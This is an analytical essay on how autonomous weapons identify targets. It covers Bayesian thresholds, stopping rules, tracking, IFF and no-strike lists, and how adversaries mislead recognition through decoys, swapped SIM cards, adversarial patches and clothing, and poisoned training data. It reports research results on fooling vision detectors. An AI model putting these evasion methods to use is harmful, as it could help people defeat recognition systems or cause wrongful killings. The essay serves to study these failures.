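A second look is useful only if it could contradict the first. Suppose the drone ignores the man's hand and photographs his face again, using the same software. If he is the brother, the software accepted him because his face resembles the bomb-maker's, so it will probably accept him again. If it accepts the bomb-maker a second time in 95% of cases and the brother in 90%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, and a second match raises the probability that the man is the bomb-maker from 44% to 45%.

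A badly designed program could treat every frame of video as new evidence. In the earlier example, the software matched the bomb-maker 80% of the time and his brother 50% of the time, so the program would multiply the odds that the man is the bomb-maker by 1.6 for each matching frame. Seven more matching frames would raise the calculated probability from 44% to more than 95%. At FarSight's speed of seven frames a second, the drone could kill the brother after watching him stand still for one second, even though the frames after the first added almost no information.

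Different kinds of evidence can also fail together. Combining face data with gait and body shape improved FarSight's open search only moderately, probably in part because distance and moving air blur all three. In Takhar, the analysts could have intercepted many more calls from Zabet Amanullah's phone without discovering that he was not Muhammad Amin.

Under Denmark's military manual, Sari notes, the intelligence behind a target should include several types of information, preferably independent of one another. Rosenzweig and Pacholska put less weight on this. They see a second check as a way to reduce false matches, but suggest that it may be unnecessary when the images are good and the software is more accurate than a person, especially if time is short. But the choice should depend on how accurate the software and the person would be together. A less accurate second check is still worth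 making if it tends to make mistakes about different people than the software does.

### When to stop looking

The drone cannot look forever, so it needs a rule for when to stop looking. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing, partly to reduce the number of munitions that inspectors had to test. The inspector sets an upper and a lower bound on the odds in advance, updates the odds after each observation, and stops as soon as the odds cross either bound.

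For the courtyard drone, the upper bound could be the firing threshold of about 95%, and the lower bound could be 2%, below which it leaves the man alone. The probability that he is the target starts at 44%. If the first look shows missing fingers, the probability rises to 97.5% and the test ends. If it shows a complete hand, the probability falls to 7%, which is between the bounds, so the drone looks again from another side. If the second look also shows a complete hand, the probability falls below 1% and the drone moves on. If the second look shows missing fingers instead, the two observations disagree and the probability is 80%, so the drone must keep looking.

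If the likelihood ratios are right and each look adds independent evidence, at most one strike in 21 will kill the wrong man, however many times the drone looks. That limit may not hold if the same error affects several looks. The software must also be calibrated, so that about 95% of the cases to which it assigns 95% really are targets. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots of many kinds, states that active information gathering needs a calibrated stopping rule. Engineers could calibrate the finger detector by flying a drone over hundreds of volunteers, but they could not do the same for the bomb-maker's brother, whom they have never photographed and may not know exists.

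Similar rules already work in other kinds of target recognition. *A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization* (2026) describes a sonar system that chooses where to observe an object from. In one example, it reached sufficient confidence after two steps and stopped. In another, the early views were ambiguous, so it moved to positions that provided information the earlier views lacked before classifying the object.

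Unlike Wald's inspectors, a drone has limited fuel. Siahkali, Hou and Gupta (2026), in *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification*, simulated a drone that had to work out which of four candidates was its target before its fuel ran out. Their example is a rescue drone looking for a survivor among several heat signatures, though the US Army Research Office partly funded the work. The drone could measure one candidate at each step, and its measurements got weaker and noisier with distance.

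An existing planning method kept all four candidates within reach for as long as possible. The new method did the same, but curved the drone's path towards the more likely candidates to get better measurements. It identified the right one in 58% of 100 runs, compared with 33% for the older method and 25% for guessing. A third version gathered even more information, but it was right only 38% of the time because its route forced it to commit to a candidate after about eight steps, while the others had nearly fifteen.

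These results support looking actively and delaying commitment, but the simulated drone's final choice would be disastrous in a weapon. When its route forced it to choose, it went to the most probable candidate. Even with the best method, it assigned the true target an average probability of only 34% at that moment. Going to the most probable candidate is sensible for a rescue drone, which has to go somewhere and harms nobody by flying to the wrong place. A weapon that is still at 34% in its last minute of battery should hold fire. The simulation also assumes that measurement errors are independent over time and that exactly one of the four candidates is the target. If a weapon's software assumed that one of the men in a courtyard had to be the bomb-maker, it would pick one of them even if the bomb-maker wasn't there.

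### Getting a better look

The simplest way to get new evidence is to move. In the simulation by Siahkali and colleagues, one measurement from 10 units away carries about as much information as ten from 30 units away. Real cameras don't follow the simulation's formula, but they capture a target in more pixels as they approach. Liu and colleagues report that the eyes of people in BRIAR's images are between 15 and 100 pixels apart. The 2004 algorithm that could distinguish identical twins by their skin needed at least 120 pixels between the eyes. A drone whose camera captured only 15 would have to cut its distance to the person to one eighth to reach 120 with the same camera.

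A different angle can help as much as a shorter distance. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several programs that choose where a drone should fly for a better view. One selects viewpoints that avoid the recognition failures caused by awkward views from above, and another identifies missing evidence and plans a path to get it. A side view could show that the long pipe on a supposed tank is a harvester's unloading pipe. It would help less in telling apart two brothers, whose faces may look alike from every angle. Flying closer also uses battery power, exposes the drone to gunfire, and may scare the man into going indoors.

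Some questions about a target require another kind of sensor. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out that even the best viewpoint cannot reveal what something is made of or what is inside it. A thermal camera might expose a wooden decoy missile launcher because it has no warm engine, but a harvester that has been working all day is as warm as a tank. The same camera can find a man in the dark but does little to identify him. Each extra sensor also adds weight and cost, and a cheap drone can carry few of them.

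Gait can contribute evidence when a man's face is hidden, and an injury may make one brother walk differently from the other. But Liu and colleagues note that gait changes with walking speed and clothing, and that clothing also changes how body shape looks. To use either, the attacker needs earlier recordings of the right man. *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* (2026) studies a more active method, in which a computer can show someone a visual cue and identify them by how they move in response. Its way of selecting cues resembles that of programs that choose each test by comparing its expected information with its cost. One use it considers is logging in to a device, where people want the computer to recognise them, unlike a man who has noticed an armed drone.

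A voice comparison could show whether the person using a phone is the person in the file, which a camera cannot do. In Takhar, it might have distinguished Amanullah from Amin if the analysts had a reliable recording of Amin. It might fail if the phone line is poor or if brothers sound alike, and a drone would have trouble recording speech over the noise of its rotors.

### Following the man

A man's movements can also be evidence of who he is. Nguyen and colleagues describe Gorgon Stare, an American surveillance system that could continuously watch a ten-by-ten-kilometre area from a drone at 7,000 metres. Each pixel covered about 15 centimetres of ground, so a man would be only a few pixels wide. Analysts could trace him back to the house he had left that morning, but could not see his face. If the bomb-maker was in another city at the time, the trace would rule this man out. A trace back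 to the bomb-maker's house would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the brother may live there too.

Unbroken tracking prevents a different error. If one camera identifies a man and a drone attacks him ten minutes later, somebody has to be sure it is the same man. Sari explains that in fast-moving operations, NATO's procedure relies on continuous tracking to keep the original identification valid until the attack. Tracking software can lose that continuity without anybody noticing. Liu and colleagues built FarSight's tracker on an earlier one that often switched identities when one person blocked another from view, and that lost track of people who left the scene and came back. They added a memory of each person's appearance to reduce these errors. The new tracker could still mix up two brothers in similar jackets who walk through the same doorway, and the system would then attribute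 everything known about one to the other.

Even perfect tracking preserves any mistake in the original identification, so it did not protect Lotfi Misto. Tracking also occupies an aircraft that commanders may need elsewhere.

### Why silence is not hostile

An IFF query to an aircraft or vehicle takes very little time, but it is a radio signal and may reveal the attacker's position. A correct reply nearly rules out an attack on a friend.

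The danger is that an attacker will assume an aircraft is hostile because it doesn't give the military identification reply. Suppose that 60% of the aircraft in an area are friendly, 30% are airliners and 10% are enemy. Friendly aircraft fail to reply 5% of the time because of faults or wrong codes, and airliners and enemy aircraft never give the military reply. Out of 100 aircraft, 3 friendly aircraft, 30 airliners and 10 enemy aircraft would fail to reply, so only 10 of those 43, or 23%, would be hostile.

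Silence after a query multiplies the odds that an aircraft is an enemy rather than a friend by twenty, but it does not change the odds that it is an enemy rather than an airliner. Other evidence is needed to tell those two apart, such as a civilian transponder code, a published flight plan or a look from close range. Repeating the query would help if a friendly aircraft's reply had been lost in noise, but not if its transponder was broken.

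### Checking the file and the map

Sometimes the weapon's sensors work well but the target record is wrong. Comparing the record with recent images can show that it is out of date, as it would have at Minab. This check takes an analyst a few minutes if the images already exist. It can fail when a building's use changes but its exterior does not. Sari cites an example from Britain's military manual, in which a headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved elsewhere. Photographs of the building might not show that change.

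A list of protected places, such as NATO's no-strike list, provides a different safeguard. A drone could store the coordinates of every hospital and school on the list in very little memory. The list can stop an attack on a correctly recorded hospital even if the drone mistakes it for a target on camera. But a place's absence from the list is very little evidence that it can be attacked. A new clinic may not have been added, and if the no-strike list and the target list were drawn from the same database, both will contain the same errors. The no-strike list can also change during an operation, and a drone that has lost its link would still be using the version it had at launch. Because the list covers only fixed places, it could not protect the bomb-maker's brother as he walks about the town.

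### Asking someone

When a target's identity is uncertain, the weapon could contact someone who knows the town, which can take fewer resources than another hour of flying. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes robots that similarly ask for clarification when a targeted question would resolve the doubt with fewer resources than sensing or probing. A neighbour could supply details that the drone's sensors mostly could not, such as that the bomb-maker is missing fingers and that his brother, who has all of his, visits on Fridays.

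An informant may be mistaken, settle a private feud or pass on a story that the enemy has planted. These failures have little to do with poor light or family resemblance, so a human source can be very valuable after a facial match. A source who learned the name from the same intelligence service would add nothing. Reaching an informant can take days and may put the informant's life at risk.

A drone could also call on the man to surrender. If he raises his hands, an attack becomes unlawful whoever he is, and if he is the bomb-maker, soldiers may be able to capture him. Failure to surrender is only weak evidence that he is the bomb-maker, because an innocent man might run from an armed machine, fail to hear it over the rotors, or not understand its language. If 80% of bomb-makers and 70% of other men would run, running has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. Calling out also gives up surprise,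 and it is useful only if the weapon can recognise a surrender and somebody can come to accept it.

### Can a robot afford to wait?

All of these checks take time, and a soldier under threat may not have any. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots have a moral advantage here, because a robot that is unsure of a target does not need to protect itself and so has no reason to fire before identifying it. He adds that a robot could carry sensors better than a soldier's eyes and ears, and combine information from distant sources faster than any person. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin calls this approach "first-do-no-harm" and suggests that a robot could take risks for civilians that soldiers find hard to accept.

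Arkin also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new information into an existing belief, which he partly blames for the American cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Not every machine would avoid it, since one that matches faces to a fixed profile ignores all other evidence. A weapon using a sequential test would, because each piece of contrary evidence lowers the odds, however high they were.

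In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood sets out the strongest form of the argument about risk, then uses it against lethal robots. A robot that is unsure whether a boy is holding a toy gun can go closer and look, whereas a soldier who did that could be shot. Losing the robot would cost its owners money they might have spent on helping people, but Wood thinks this loss will rarely matter as much as a human life.

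Armed forces may not build robots to wait before firing, even though Arkin and Wood are right that a robot could wait despite the risk. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, the political scientist Frank Sauer mentions the claim that machines could delay returning fire, but also notes that autonomy appeals to militaries partly because it eliminates the delay between a command and its execution. Armed forces that want this speed may see every additional look at a target as a defect.

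The most practical objection to looking again is that drones have limited endurance. The Harpy can search for about two and a half hours, and a small quadcopter usually has much less time. Sooner or later the drone must fire, return or crash. This limits how many looks it can take, but it does not justify firing below the threshold. If the drone cannot return, its designers can have it come down in an empty field, so holding fire would cost the price of the drone.

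Lost links are a more serious problem, because several of the best checks need information from outside the drone. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, explains that an enemy can jam or destroy the communications that remotely operated aircraft depend on, and that this is one of the main reasons for making weapons autonomous. A jammed drone can still move, look and hold fire, but it cannot get data from a neighbouring drone, a new photograph or an updated no-strike list. Autonomy is therefore most attractive in situations where the drone has the fewest independent sources of evidence, and in those situations it should hold fire more often.

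Sometimes waiting endangers other people. If the man in the courtyard may be about to detonate a bomb beside a friendly patrol, the robot's own safety is irrelevant. A commander who accepts the formula without a fixed minimum could account for this danger by increasing *B*. If *B* doubled, *C* would be only ten times as large and the threshold would fall from 95% to 91%. To justify firing at 44%, the commander would have to believe that a correct strike did about 1.3 times as much good as a wrongful killing did harm. That might be true if the strike would save several soldiers, and a fixed minimum that prevented it could lead to their deaths. The dilemma is less common than it seems, because people who attack a patrol usually show by their conduct, such as shooting, that they are lawful targets, even if their names are unknown.

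Fleeting targets raise a similar difficulty. Rosenzweig and Pacholska think the decision to seek confirmation should depend on how immediate the threat is, how much danger soldiers would face in checking, and whether another chance to attack is likely. If the threat is not immediate and another chance is likely, they say, doubt about identity may require the attacker to cancel. This is sound for a target above the threshold, because the attacker may lose a permissible shot by waiting. Below the threshold, the lack of another chance does not justify firing, because it does not make the man any more likely to be the bomb-maker.

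Some kinds of combat leave no time for a second look. Sparrow notes that fighting between modern aircraft may depend on decisions made in seconds. Missile defence leaves similarly little time, but a fast object diving at a warship is rarely civilian. The hardest cases combine little time with many possible innocent explanations, and a weapon that cannot resolve them in time should not have permission to attack on its own.

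Sparrow's more basic reply is that more time does not help a machine that cannot understand what it sees. In some places, men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a disused tank may sit in a playground for children to climb on. By circling such a tank for longer, a drone could become more certain that it was a tank without learning why it was there. Arkin concedes much of this. His 2013 paper lists recognising targets, and people who are wounded or surrendering, among the profound challenges still unsolved. He expected robots to surpass soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. Object recognition has improved enormously since then, but it does not by itself show an object's purpose.

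Wood argues instead that the robot's ability to take risks may make killing unnecessary, since it can approach a man safely and aim better than any soldier, and the law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. This argument applies less to a small drone that carries only explosives and cannot arrest anybody. Capture still matters because *B* measures how much better killing the bomb-maker is than the best alternative, which may be to keep watching while soldiers surround the house. If a good chance of capture halved *B*, the harm of a wrongful killing would be forty times the benefit of a correct strike. The threshold would rise to 97.6%, so the drone, which reached 97.5% after counting the man's fingers, would have to hold fire.

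## How can an adversary manipulate an identification?

In the calculations so far, the bomb-maker's brother walked into the courtyard by chance. Someone could also send him there, wearing the bomb-maker's coat and carrying the bomb-maker's phone. An opponent may want an autonomous weapon to miss a real target, attack a decoy, strike its own side, or kill a civilian or a rival. To do this, the opponent can change how a person or object looks, what signals they give off, what the attacker's records contain, or what informants tell the attacker.

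### Hiding a real target

In autumn 2023, Russia began putting tyres on the wings of its bombers at Engels, an air base about 480 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Some observers thought the tyres were crude armour against drones. Another explanation is that Russia wanted to confuse missiles such as the British-French Storm Shadow, which compares an infrared image of what lies ahead with a stored library of targets.

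The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, supported the second explanation in a public discussion. Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. This is weaker evidence than the article's headline suggests, because Moore spoke about image recognition in general and did not report that any missile had missed a bomber. Russia has not explained the tyres, as SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes, and they did not protect the aircraft that Ukraine attacked in Operation Spider's Web in 2025. But Ukraine used small drones in that raid, so it did not test the tyres against image-matching missiles. Russia also repainted warships of its Black Sea Fleet, very likely to break up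 the outlines that such missiles look for, according to The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*. The success rates of the tyres and the paint are unknown.

The effect of ordinary camouflage is easier to measure. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multispectral covers (which disguise a vehicle at wavelengths the eye cannot see as well as visible ones). The vehicles were mostly still in plain view, but the detector had trouble telling one type from another. Six of the seven types in the camouflage test, including the Russian T-90, American M1A2 and German Leopard 2 tanks, had similar barrels, turrets, hulls and tracks. A crew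 that hides its tank from the enemy under a net might therefore cause its own side's drones to mistake it for an enemy tank.

The researchers then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs. On a 100-point scale, the detector's accuracy rose by about 20 points for foliage and 14 for netting. It rose by only about 4 points for multispectral covers, even after the researchers adapted the software with real examples.

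A man who knows that an attacker is tracking his phone can hide by parting with it. An anonymous former American drone operator told The Intercept (2014) that some Taliban leaders would put their SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to the network, into a bag at a meeting, mix them up and each take one home. If ten men draw cards at random, each has a one in ten chance of getting his own back, so an analyst who still trusts the old list of who has which card will be wrong about nine of them on average, even though every phone's location is correct.

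Only the former operator described the bag, but Brandon Bryant, who had operated sensors on US Air Force drones, also said that targets had learned to change their cards and phones. The other men at a Taliban meeting were probably fighters too, so swapping cards there mostly exposed one fighter to a strike planned for another. But the former operator also said that some targets who did not know about the tracking lent their phones to friends, spouses and children. A weapon that homes in on the phone would attack the borrower instead.

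### Patterns that software misreads

A physical adversarial pattern is a printed design optimised by computer to make recognition software fail. Its maker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the picture until the answer is wrong, whereas developers train a network by adjusting it to suit the pictures. A person would still see a car with a strange poster on it or a man in a boldly patterned shirt.

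These patterns often work less well in the real world, because printing, sunlight and distance change their colours and blur their details. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patterns on real cars, filmed from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's confidence score for the cars fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. The layout that had done best in simulation did worse outdoors. Even random patterns reduced detection considerably in simulation, so some of the effect probably comes from covering part of the car.

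Woo and Lee used an old detector and knew everything about how it worked. An army might gain such knowledge in war by recovering the computer from an enemy drone, and could then test patterns on the software its enemy is using. Ukrainian experts could read code and images from the unencrypted computer of the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that one camouflage method fooled three families of recognition software between 66% and 73% of the time. However, the target was a 1:18 scale model, and mud, rain and distance might spoil the effect on a real vehicle.

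Researchers have had more success using clothes to hide people from detectors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, made a patterned shirt and trousers and filmed two people wearing them while turning in a circle. A detector without any defence failed to find the person in 96% of the images. It still failed in more than 64% with each of the nine published defences they tested.

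*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports more success at defending detectors. The researchers attacked 11 detectors with 94 types of pattern and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding people and penalises false alarms. The score averaged 31 without a defence and 77 with the best one. This result differs from the one for the clothes at least partly because the clothes covered most of the body and their makers had optimised them against defended detectors. When Zheng and colleagues let the attacker take the defence into account, many of the defences also did much worse.

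One of the defences that held up best against these informed attackers took about 30 seconds to process each image. It also tended to mistake people for patterns and remove them from the picture. If a weapon is supposed to break off an attack when it detects bystanders, this defence could stop it from detecting them.

The patterns are less effective at a distance. In a physical test with printed patterns, detection scores rose from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to nine metres. In one collection of aerial images that Nguyen and colleagues describe, most people are no more than about 32 pixels in size. At that scale, a pattern on a shirt would largely disappear, along with most of what distinguishes one man from another. A borrowed coat might then be enough of a disguise.

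### Drawing fire onto a decoy

Russia has painted outlines of bombers beside the real ones on the tarmac at Engels air base. The War Zone reports that Ukraine has used physical decoys even more than Russia has. It is hard to find out how well decoys work, because an army that hits a wooden launcher may report destroying a real one, and the army that built the decoy has good reason not to correct the mistake.

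Suppose a valley contains five missile launchers and 15 wooden decoys that a weapon cannot tell apart from them. On average, three out of four attacks will hit a decoy, and destroying all five launchers could take 20 weapons. Each attack on a decoy wastes a weapon, and if the decoy stands beside a farmhouse, the attack may also kill the family living there.

An aircraft painted on the ground has no height, so a second camera angle should expose it. David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that nobody would take an inflatable F-35 for a real fighter any more. A convincing decoy also has to imitate the signals an aircraft gives off and the routine activity around it. An hour of observation might reveal that no fuel truck ever comes, but a weapon that dives at its first match would not collect that evidence.

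Adversarial patterns could add a new kind of decoy. Zheng and colleagues describe "appearing attacks", in which a pattern makes the software report a target that is not there, and distinguish them from patterns that hide an object.

### Turning an attacker on its own side

An enemy may be able to cause friendly fire without imitating anyone. In June 2026, Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they were the pilots of two F-5 fighters that had attacked Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait. They said they had flown below 50 feet in radio silence, and claimed the raid had confused the Kuwaitis so badly that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the three American F-15Es (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*).

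The raid itself is plausible. NBC News, citing anonymous American officials, reported in April that an F-5 struck the base. Trevithick (2026) writes in The War Zone that in August Glen VanHerck, a retired US general who once commanded North America's air defences, spoke of the raid as a fact. It is unclear whether VanHerck had inside knowledge, and CENTCOM declined to comment. ASL19 was sceptical in its May fact-check, *The Iranian F-5 Strike in Kuwait* (2026), because NBC had provided no images or operational details and people were sharing AI-generated videos of the attack.

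There is much less evidence that the raid caused the shootdown. AP's *US says Kuwait mistakenly downed 3 American jets during Iranian attacks* reports that Iranian state television claimed in March that Iran had targeted one of the jets. That claim is hard to reconcile with the pilots' story. The pilots said they flew on the second day of the war, but the shootdown happened at about 7 a.m. on the third, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They may have counted the days differently, or the raid may have ended long before the shootdown. They also had no obvious way to know what the Kuwaiti pilot believed, and Iran had a reason to claim credit.

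Friendly fire also happens without enemy deception. In 2003 an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Inquiries found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly and that the missile's operators lacked training, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

Even so, a raid could cause friendly fire in the way the Iranians described. In the earlier IFF example, only 23% of the aircraft that failed to reply were hostile, mainly because so many were airliners. Suppose a raid has cleared the airliners from the sky, and the defenders now believe that 40 of every 100 aircraft are hostile and 60 are friendly. If 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, 3 friendly and 40 hostile aircraft will be silent, and the defenders will conclude that a silent aircraft is 93% likely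 to be hostile. But if the raiders have already left, every silent aircraft is friendly. The raid changed what the defenders expected to see, so the enemy did not need to tamper with a transponder or disguise an aircraft. An autonomous weapon that raised its estimate of the threat after each attack could make the same mistake.

### Getting an attacker to kill a rival

On 24 May 2010, or 25 May in some accounts, an American strike in Yemen's Marib province killed the province's deputy governor, Jaber al-Shabwani. He was a mediator and had reportedly gone to ask al-Qaeda members to surrender. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian deaths from air strikes, identifies the local al-Qaeda leader as his brother and estimates that the strike killed three to six civilians and one or two militants.

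The Yemeni government had supplied intelligence for the strike, and al-Shabwani had fallen out with the family of the president, Ali Abdullah Saleh. In late 2011 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some American officials suspected Yemen of feeding them false intelligence. "We think we got played," one of them said, according to Naharnet's *U.S. Officials Fear They were 'Played' in 2010 Yemen Strike*. Other American officials doubted there had been a plot. According to the *Journal* article, as quoted by the blog emptywheel, Saleh's government denied misleading anyone and said the president had been furious to learn of the death.

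Al-Shabwani's father rejected the denial. Newser's *US Thinks Saleh Tricked It Into Killing Rival* quotes him: "The government knew," he said, "because they sent him there." Newser adds that a Yemeni intelligence officer was reportedly at the meeting and survived. If so, someone in the government probably knew who would attend, but anyone plotting to have al-Shabwani killed would also have been risking the officer's life.

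American incompetence is another possible explanation. An official involved in the operation told the *Journal* that the US special operations command, JSOC, "wasn't as up to speed as they should have been" about who was at such meetings. It is reasonable to suspect a plot, because the Yemeni government had a motive and controlled much of the information, but the public evidence does not establish that anyone in the government intended al-Shabwani to die.

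If there was a plot, the plotters may not have needed to lie. Several news reports placed an al-Qaeda figure at the scene, so the tip seems to have been true, but it left out the mediator, al-Shabwani. A drone with perfect face recognition could have identified the al-Qaeda man and still killed al-Shabwani beside him.

The death also had consequences that an enemy might want. Al-Shabwani's tribe attacked an oil pipeline in response, and continued sabotage and fuel shortages cost Yemen billions of dollars. Press reports collected by Airwars also describe the strike as a propaganda success for al-Qaeda, and the United States did not strike in Yemen again for a year. An opponent can therefore gain from tricking an attacker into killing a civilian, even if the opponent has no interest in the victim.

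A more technical way to do this would be to disguise an innocent person's face as the target's. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, in which a person only avoids recognition, from impersonation, in which the software mistakes them for a specific person. Researchers have tried make-up, glasses and 3D-printed masks, but these attacks have been hard to make work in real conditions and often need special equipment or tailoring to one face. It would be easier for the courtyard drone's opponents to ask the brother to visit.

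### Deception in the file

An opponent could also put the brother's photograph in the bomb-maker's file. A hacker or a bribed clerk could do this, or an honest clerk might enter an informant's lie. An attacker might instead insert malicious examples into the pictures that developers use to train recognition software, a method that *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) calls poisoning. Unlike a disguise, which fools only the drones that see it, a false file or a poisoned training set may mislead every drone that relies on it.

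| What the deceiver changes | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Tyres on a bomber, a painted aircraft | Another angle, heat or movement |
| Signals | Swapped SIM cards | A face or voice that does not fit the phone's supposed owner |
| Records | The brother's photograph in the bomb-maker's file | An older copy of the file or someone who knows both men |
| Human sources | A tip that leaves out a mediator | An informant with no connection to the first |

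A drone can sometimes detect a change in appearance or signals by itself. It has little chance of detecting a false record or a misleading tip, because that information determines whom it looks for.

### Why deception differs from noise

Engineers usually measure error rates on people who were not selected to fool the software. If cases of type *i* make up a share *w*ᵢ of the test and the software gets a fraction *e*ᵢ of them wrong, the measured error rate is Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ. An opponent can change these shares. If the opponent can choose every case, they will pick the type the software gets wrong most often, and the error rate in the field will be the largest *e*ᵢ.

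Suppose the software falsely matches one stranger in a million but mistakes the brother for the bomb-maker half the time it sees him. A test on strangers alone would give an error rate of one in a million. If the enemy arranges for the drone to see only the brother, the error rate is 50%, although the software has not changed.

Opponents also respond to improvements. Moore worried that a military might spend six months training a model to recognise aircraft covered with tyres, only for the enemy to put something else on top the next day. Moore wanted users near the front to be able to label new images and retrain models. That would shorten the delay in adapting, but it would also give an enemy more chances to influence the training data.

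Zheng and colleagues retrained several defences on a wider range of patterns and improved their scores by an average of 15 points. Against one kind of pattern left out of the retraining, one defence's score rose from 4 to 71 and another's only from 18 to 22. A defence may therefore cope with a new kind of pattern or fail almost completely, and it is hard to know which before an enemy uses that pattern.

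### If the evidence is planted

The missing fingers raised the drone's estimate of the probability that the man in the courtyard was the bomb-maker to 97.5%. This evidence had a likelihood ratio of 50, which is the rate of correct reports (90%) divided by the rate of false reports (1.8%). The false-report rate accounts for honest mistakes but not deception.

Now suppose that, if the man is not the bomb-maker, there is a 10% chance that somebody has planted the feature on him by disguising his hand. The deceiver would want the drone to see it, so assume that the software always reports a planted feature. For a man who is not the bomb-maker, the probability of the report becomes

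0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.116.

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.116, or about 8. This raises the certainty from 44% to only about 86%, which is below the 95% threshold, so the drone should not fire.

A better camera would not solve the problem. Even if the software made no errors of its own, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.1 = 10, nor the certainty 89%. With the original software, the chance of planting would have to be below about 1.8% before the drone could fire. Testing the software cannot show how likely an enemy is to plant this feature on this man, so somebody has to estimate that from what the enemy knows, wants and can do.

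The false evidence could also be in the file. An informant might have said that the bomb-maker is missing two fingers when his brother is the one missing them. A 10% chance of this also lowers the drone's certainty to about 86%. If the informant did lie, the drone would be more likely to identify the brother as the bomb-maker, and it would treat the real bomb-maker's complete hand as evidence that he was someone else.

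The possibility of a planted injury weakens the case for firing much more than the case for holding fire. If the drone sees a complete hand, its confidence that the man is the target still falls from 44% to about 8%, compared with 7% when nobody suspected planting. An opponent who wants the brother dead has no reason to make him look less like the target. The bomb-maker has a reason to hide his own injury, but if he succeeds, the only result is that the drone doesn't fire at him.

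### Would independent sources make deception too costly?

Defenders of better verification can reply that deceiving several sources is much harder than deceiving one. A second clue helps to the extent that it is hard to fake along with the first. Suppose the drone also looks for a limp, which is as good a clue as the missing fingers. If everyone who could fake the hand would also fake the limp, then even when the drone detects both features, the probability that it has identified the right person is still only about 86%. If only one in ten of those people could also fake the limp, the probability rises to about 98%.

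Using different sensors is therefore not enough if one person can arrange what all of them detect. A man who sends the brother to the courtyard can give him the coat, the phone and a walking stick. A hospital record from ten years ago and the word of a neighbour who dislikes the man are better checks, because he would find it harder to change the record or persuade the neighbour to lie.

The US military reportedly required at least two sources of intelligence before a strike, but the former drone operator told The Intercept that both often involved data from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. A White House spokesperson replied that American assessments did not rely on a single piece of information. Both statements could be true, since analysts can draw many pieces of information from the same phone. Independent sources may also be scarce where attackers need them most. The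 operator said JSOC had almost no human sources in Yemen, so it would have had trouble checking what the Yemeni government told it about a meeting in Marib.

### Disarming a weapon by making it suspicious

Engineers could program a weapon to hold fire at any sign of trickery, but an enemy could exploit that too by putting an obviously suspicious pattern on a real missile launcher, which might take less effort than hiding it. False alarms would add to the problem, as with the defence that mistook ordinary people for such patterns.

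This weakness is probably acceptable in the courtyard drone. If the bomb-maker wears a strange shirt and the drone leaves, the attacker loses one opportunity, while killing the brother would be twenty times as bad as a correct strike is good. The weakness is more serious in a weapon meant to stop a launcher from firing at a city. Commanders who let several launchers escape this way might order the safeguard switched off, and the enemy could then go back to planting evidence.

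A less exploitable rule would discount only the evidence that the trick could have affected. A suspicious pattern on a launcher is a reason to distrust the camera's label, but not the radar track of a rocket just fired from the same spot. If the remaining evidence is strong enough, the weapon can still attack. In the courtyard, if someone might have disguised the hand, the drone would have to discount the missing fingers. It would then have only a face that two brothers share, and the probability of a correct identification would be 44%.

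## How does manipulation change the rules of engagement?

An army may lawfully put tyres on its bombers or build wooden decoy missile launchers, but it may not disguise a real launcher as an ambulance and then fire it at soldiers. Sending the bomb-maker's brother into the courtyard to die breaks other rules. The attacker keeps its own legal duties whatever the enemy has done, and its rules of engagement must specify what a weapon may do when some of its evidence looks false.

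### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, which are acts that mislead an enemy, or tempt him to act recklessly, without breaking the law of war. The article's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It also prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to trust in a protection that the law of war grants, intending to betray that trust. Pretending to surrender, to be wounded, to be a civilian or to belong to the United Nations can be perfidy.

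Hiding a launcher under a net misleads the enemy about where it is, while disguising it as an ambulance misleads them about whether they may attack it. The disguise also endangers people who had no part in it, because soldiers who have lost friends to a fake ambulance may fire at the next real one.

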